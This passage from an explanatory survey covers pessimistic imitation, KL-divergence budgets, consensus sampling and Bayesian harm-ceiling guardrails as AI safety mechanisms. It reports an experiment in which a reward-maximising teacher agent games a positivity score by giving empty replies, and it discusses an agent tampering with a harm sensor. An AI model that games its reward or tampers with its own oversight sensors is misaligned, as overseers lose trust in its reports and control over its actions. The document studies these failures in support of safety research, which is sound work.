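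The bound doesn't depend on how careful the mentor is, how much data the imitator has seen or how long the agent keeps acting. More data uses up some of the simple new events, but they run out extremely slowly, and the agent can imitate the base policy without using any of its budget until one occurs. The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats, about 29 bits, is too large, because the extra code almost certainly takes more than 29 bits. But even a small allowance of 0.01 nats per word adds up to 10,000 nats over a million words.

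Other measures of distance can be worse, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% lets the agent give up to 1% probability to a plan that the mentor would never follow. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base policy copies the mentor perfectly.

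The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base policy. As long as the true mentor-model is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the mentor. Suppose mentor-model A now gives the ice a probability of 0 and B still gives it 0.4. The Bayesian imitator gives the ice 0.2, so the agent can choose it with certainty if b is at least about 1.6. The pessimistic imitator gives it 0, so the agent cannot choose it for any finite b.

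The agent must then be free to decline to act and ask for help, because there may be no complete policy within its budget. The size of the budget still matters, because with 20 nats the agent could do with certainty something that the mentor does once in 485 million times. Nobody has a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

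### The teacher who says nothing

An experiment with Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, tested part of the argument. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model, with no further training, played the student. The agent's reward was the positivity of each student reply, which another program scored from 0 to 1. The base model was also the base policy, and the agent could diverge from it by up to a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

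With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies also let many more replies fit within the 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of a conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few replies. After that, empty replies used little of it, because the base model by then gave them a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same, but less reliably.

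A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student's "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and chose the base model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

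The experiment shows that a reward maximiser can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. However, its results come from only six trained agents, none of which used the pessimistic imitator, and it involved no unprecedented event.

Another remedy is to make the reward pessimistic. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a limit on KL divergence than without one, while policies trained on a reward that was itself trained to be pessimistic did better without the limit. These experiments measured ordinary performance, but the theorem concerns rare behaviour in new situations.

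### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar minimum to whole outputs of several generative models. Its algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, it returns each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does.

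The probability that consensus sampling returns an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the algorithm works without being told which models are safe. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

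Disagreement between models is again the weakness, because even harmless language models may put most of their probability on different long answers, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a version that, after the last rejection, returns one of the rejected candidates with probability one half instead of always abstaining.

### A ceiling on the probability of harm

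*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses a worst case to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action another agent proposes and blocks it if it looks too dangerous. Its "theories" are world-models that also give each action a probability of harm. The guardrail picks out the plausible theories with the same rule as the imitator, again using a share α. If the true theory has a prior weight of w and α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

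P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the maximum, over plausible theories, of P(harm)

This holds because, with that probability, the true theory never leaves the set, so the highest prediction in the set can't be lower than the true theory's.

For the robot at the lake, suppose crossing has a 1% chance of harm under the theories with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and a 90% chance under the theory with a weight of 0.1. The posterior average is 9.9%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would let the robot cross if it used the average. With α = 0.05, the ceiling is 90%, so the guardrail blocks the crossing. If the third theory is true and its prior weight was also 0.1, α must be below 0.001 for a 99% guarantee.

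The bound requires the true theory to be on a countable list with a positive prior weight. It also requires a definition of harm, data relevant to it and exact posterior weights. The data don't have to be independent, but if they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule eventually works. This rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the upper bound. The proof doesn't establish how much data this takes.

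The ceiling applies to one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of being fatal, has a 93% chance of dying.

### How often it would block harmless actions

Nobody has a bound on this, and the paper lists it as the first open problem. Its experimental results are discouraging. An agent chose among ten slot machines, each with a different combination of ten features. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward, and a machine exploded, killing the agent, if the reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the theories.

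There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so the theorem's guarantee holds with 99% probability only if α is below about one in 100,000. With α that small, the set contains every list before the first pull, including the one under which all ten features add to the reward and every machine has its highest possible chance of exploding. If the guardrail rejects every machine, the episode ends before the agent can collect any evidence against that list.

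A richer list of theories would make this worse. Suppose one theory holds nearly all the posterior, and each extra bit of program halves a theory's weight. If α is one in a million, the guardrail must account for any variant that makes an untried action harmful and takes at most 19 extra bits to describe. It would block most simple new actions, harmless or not, until somebody else had tried them. The paper suggests adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

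The same caution can help prevent tampering. One theory may be that harm occurs when people are hurt, and another that it occurs when a sensor records that they are. While the sensor works, the two theories fit the evidence equally well, so with a small enough α both probably stay in the set. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the wrong theory.

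### Dropping the maximum

Later work from some of the same researchers relies less on the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that keeps a posterior over theories to avoid overconfident predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives it a guardrail that uses one estimate of the posterior probability of harm, with no maximum over theories. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. This works better than a fixed ceiling on the probability of harm when inaction is dangerous. A 10% ceiling, for example, would forbid the robot under the landslide both to stay and to cross.

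Bengio and colleagues' theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. The chance of this is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They don't prove that C is small. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so an honest predictor still puts the risk of crossing at 9.9% even if the ice really is thin.

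### What each use needs and guarantees

| | Pessimistic agent | Pessimistic imitator | Harm ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst case over | World-models | Mentor-models | Theories of the world and of harm |
| Must have on its list | The true environment and its disaster variants | The mentor's true policy | The true theory, including what counts as harm |
| Also needs | Rewards and a mentor | A mentor | Data about harm and an agent to propose actions |
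| Probably guarantees | It is never the first to cause a given simple event | Events the mentor would almost never cause stay unlikely | No action's true risk exceeds the ceiling |

Of the three designs, the pessimistic agent needs the most extreme setting for a complicated event, because its 1 − β must also allow for the tiny prior weight of that event's disaster variant. The other two need only α < δ × w. But w can be tiny for an imitator, since a program that reproduces a person's choices exactly may be extremely long. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help only if the rival models predict different choices during that time.

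The imitator's guarantee covers delayed harm more easily than the agent's does. If the mentor would almost never end up in the lake, the theorem applies to that outcome, and no program has to predict which action leads to it. But the imitator does not predict whether the ice will hold, so it repeats its mentor's mistakes. A guardrail that predicts harm could block those mistakes too, but someone would have to define harm, which Cohen and Hutter set out to avoid.
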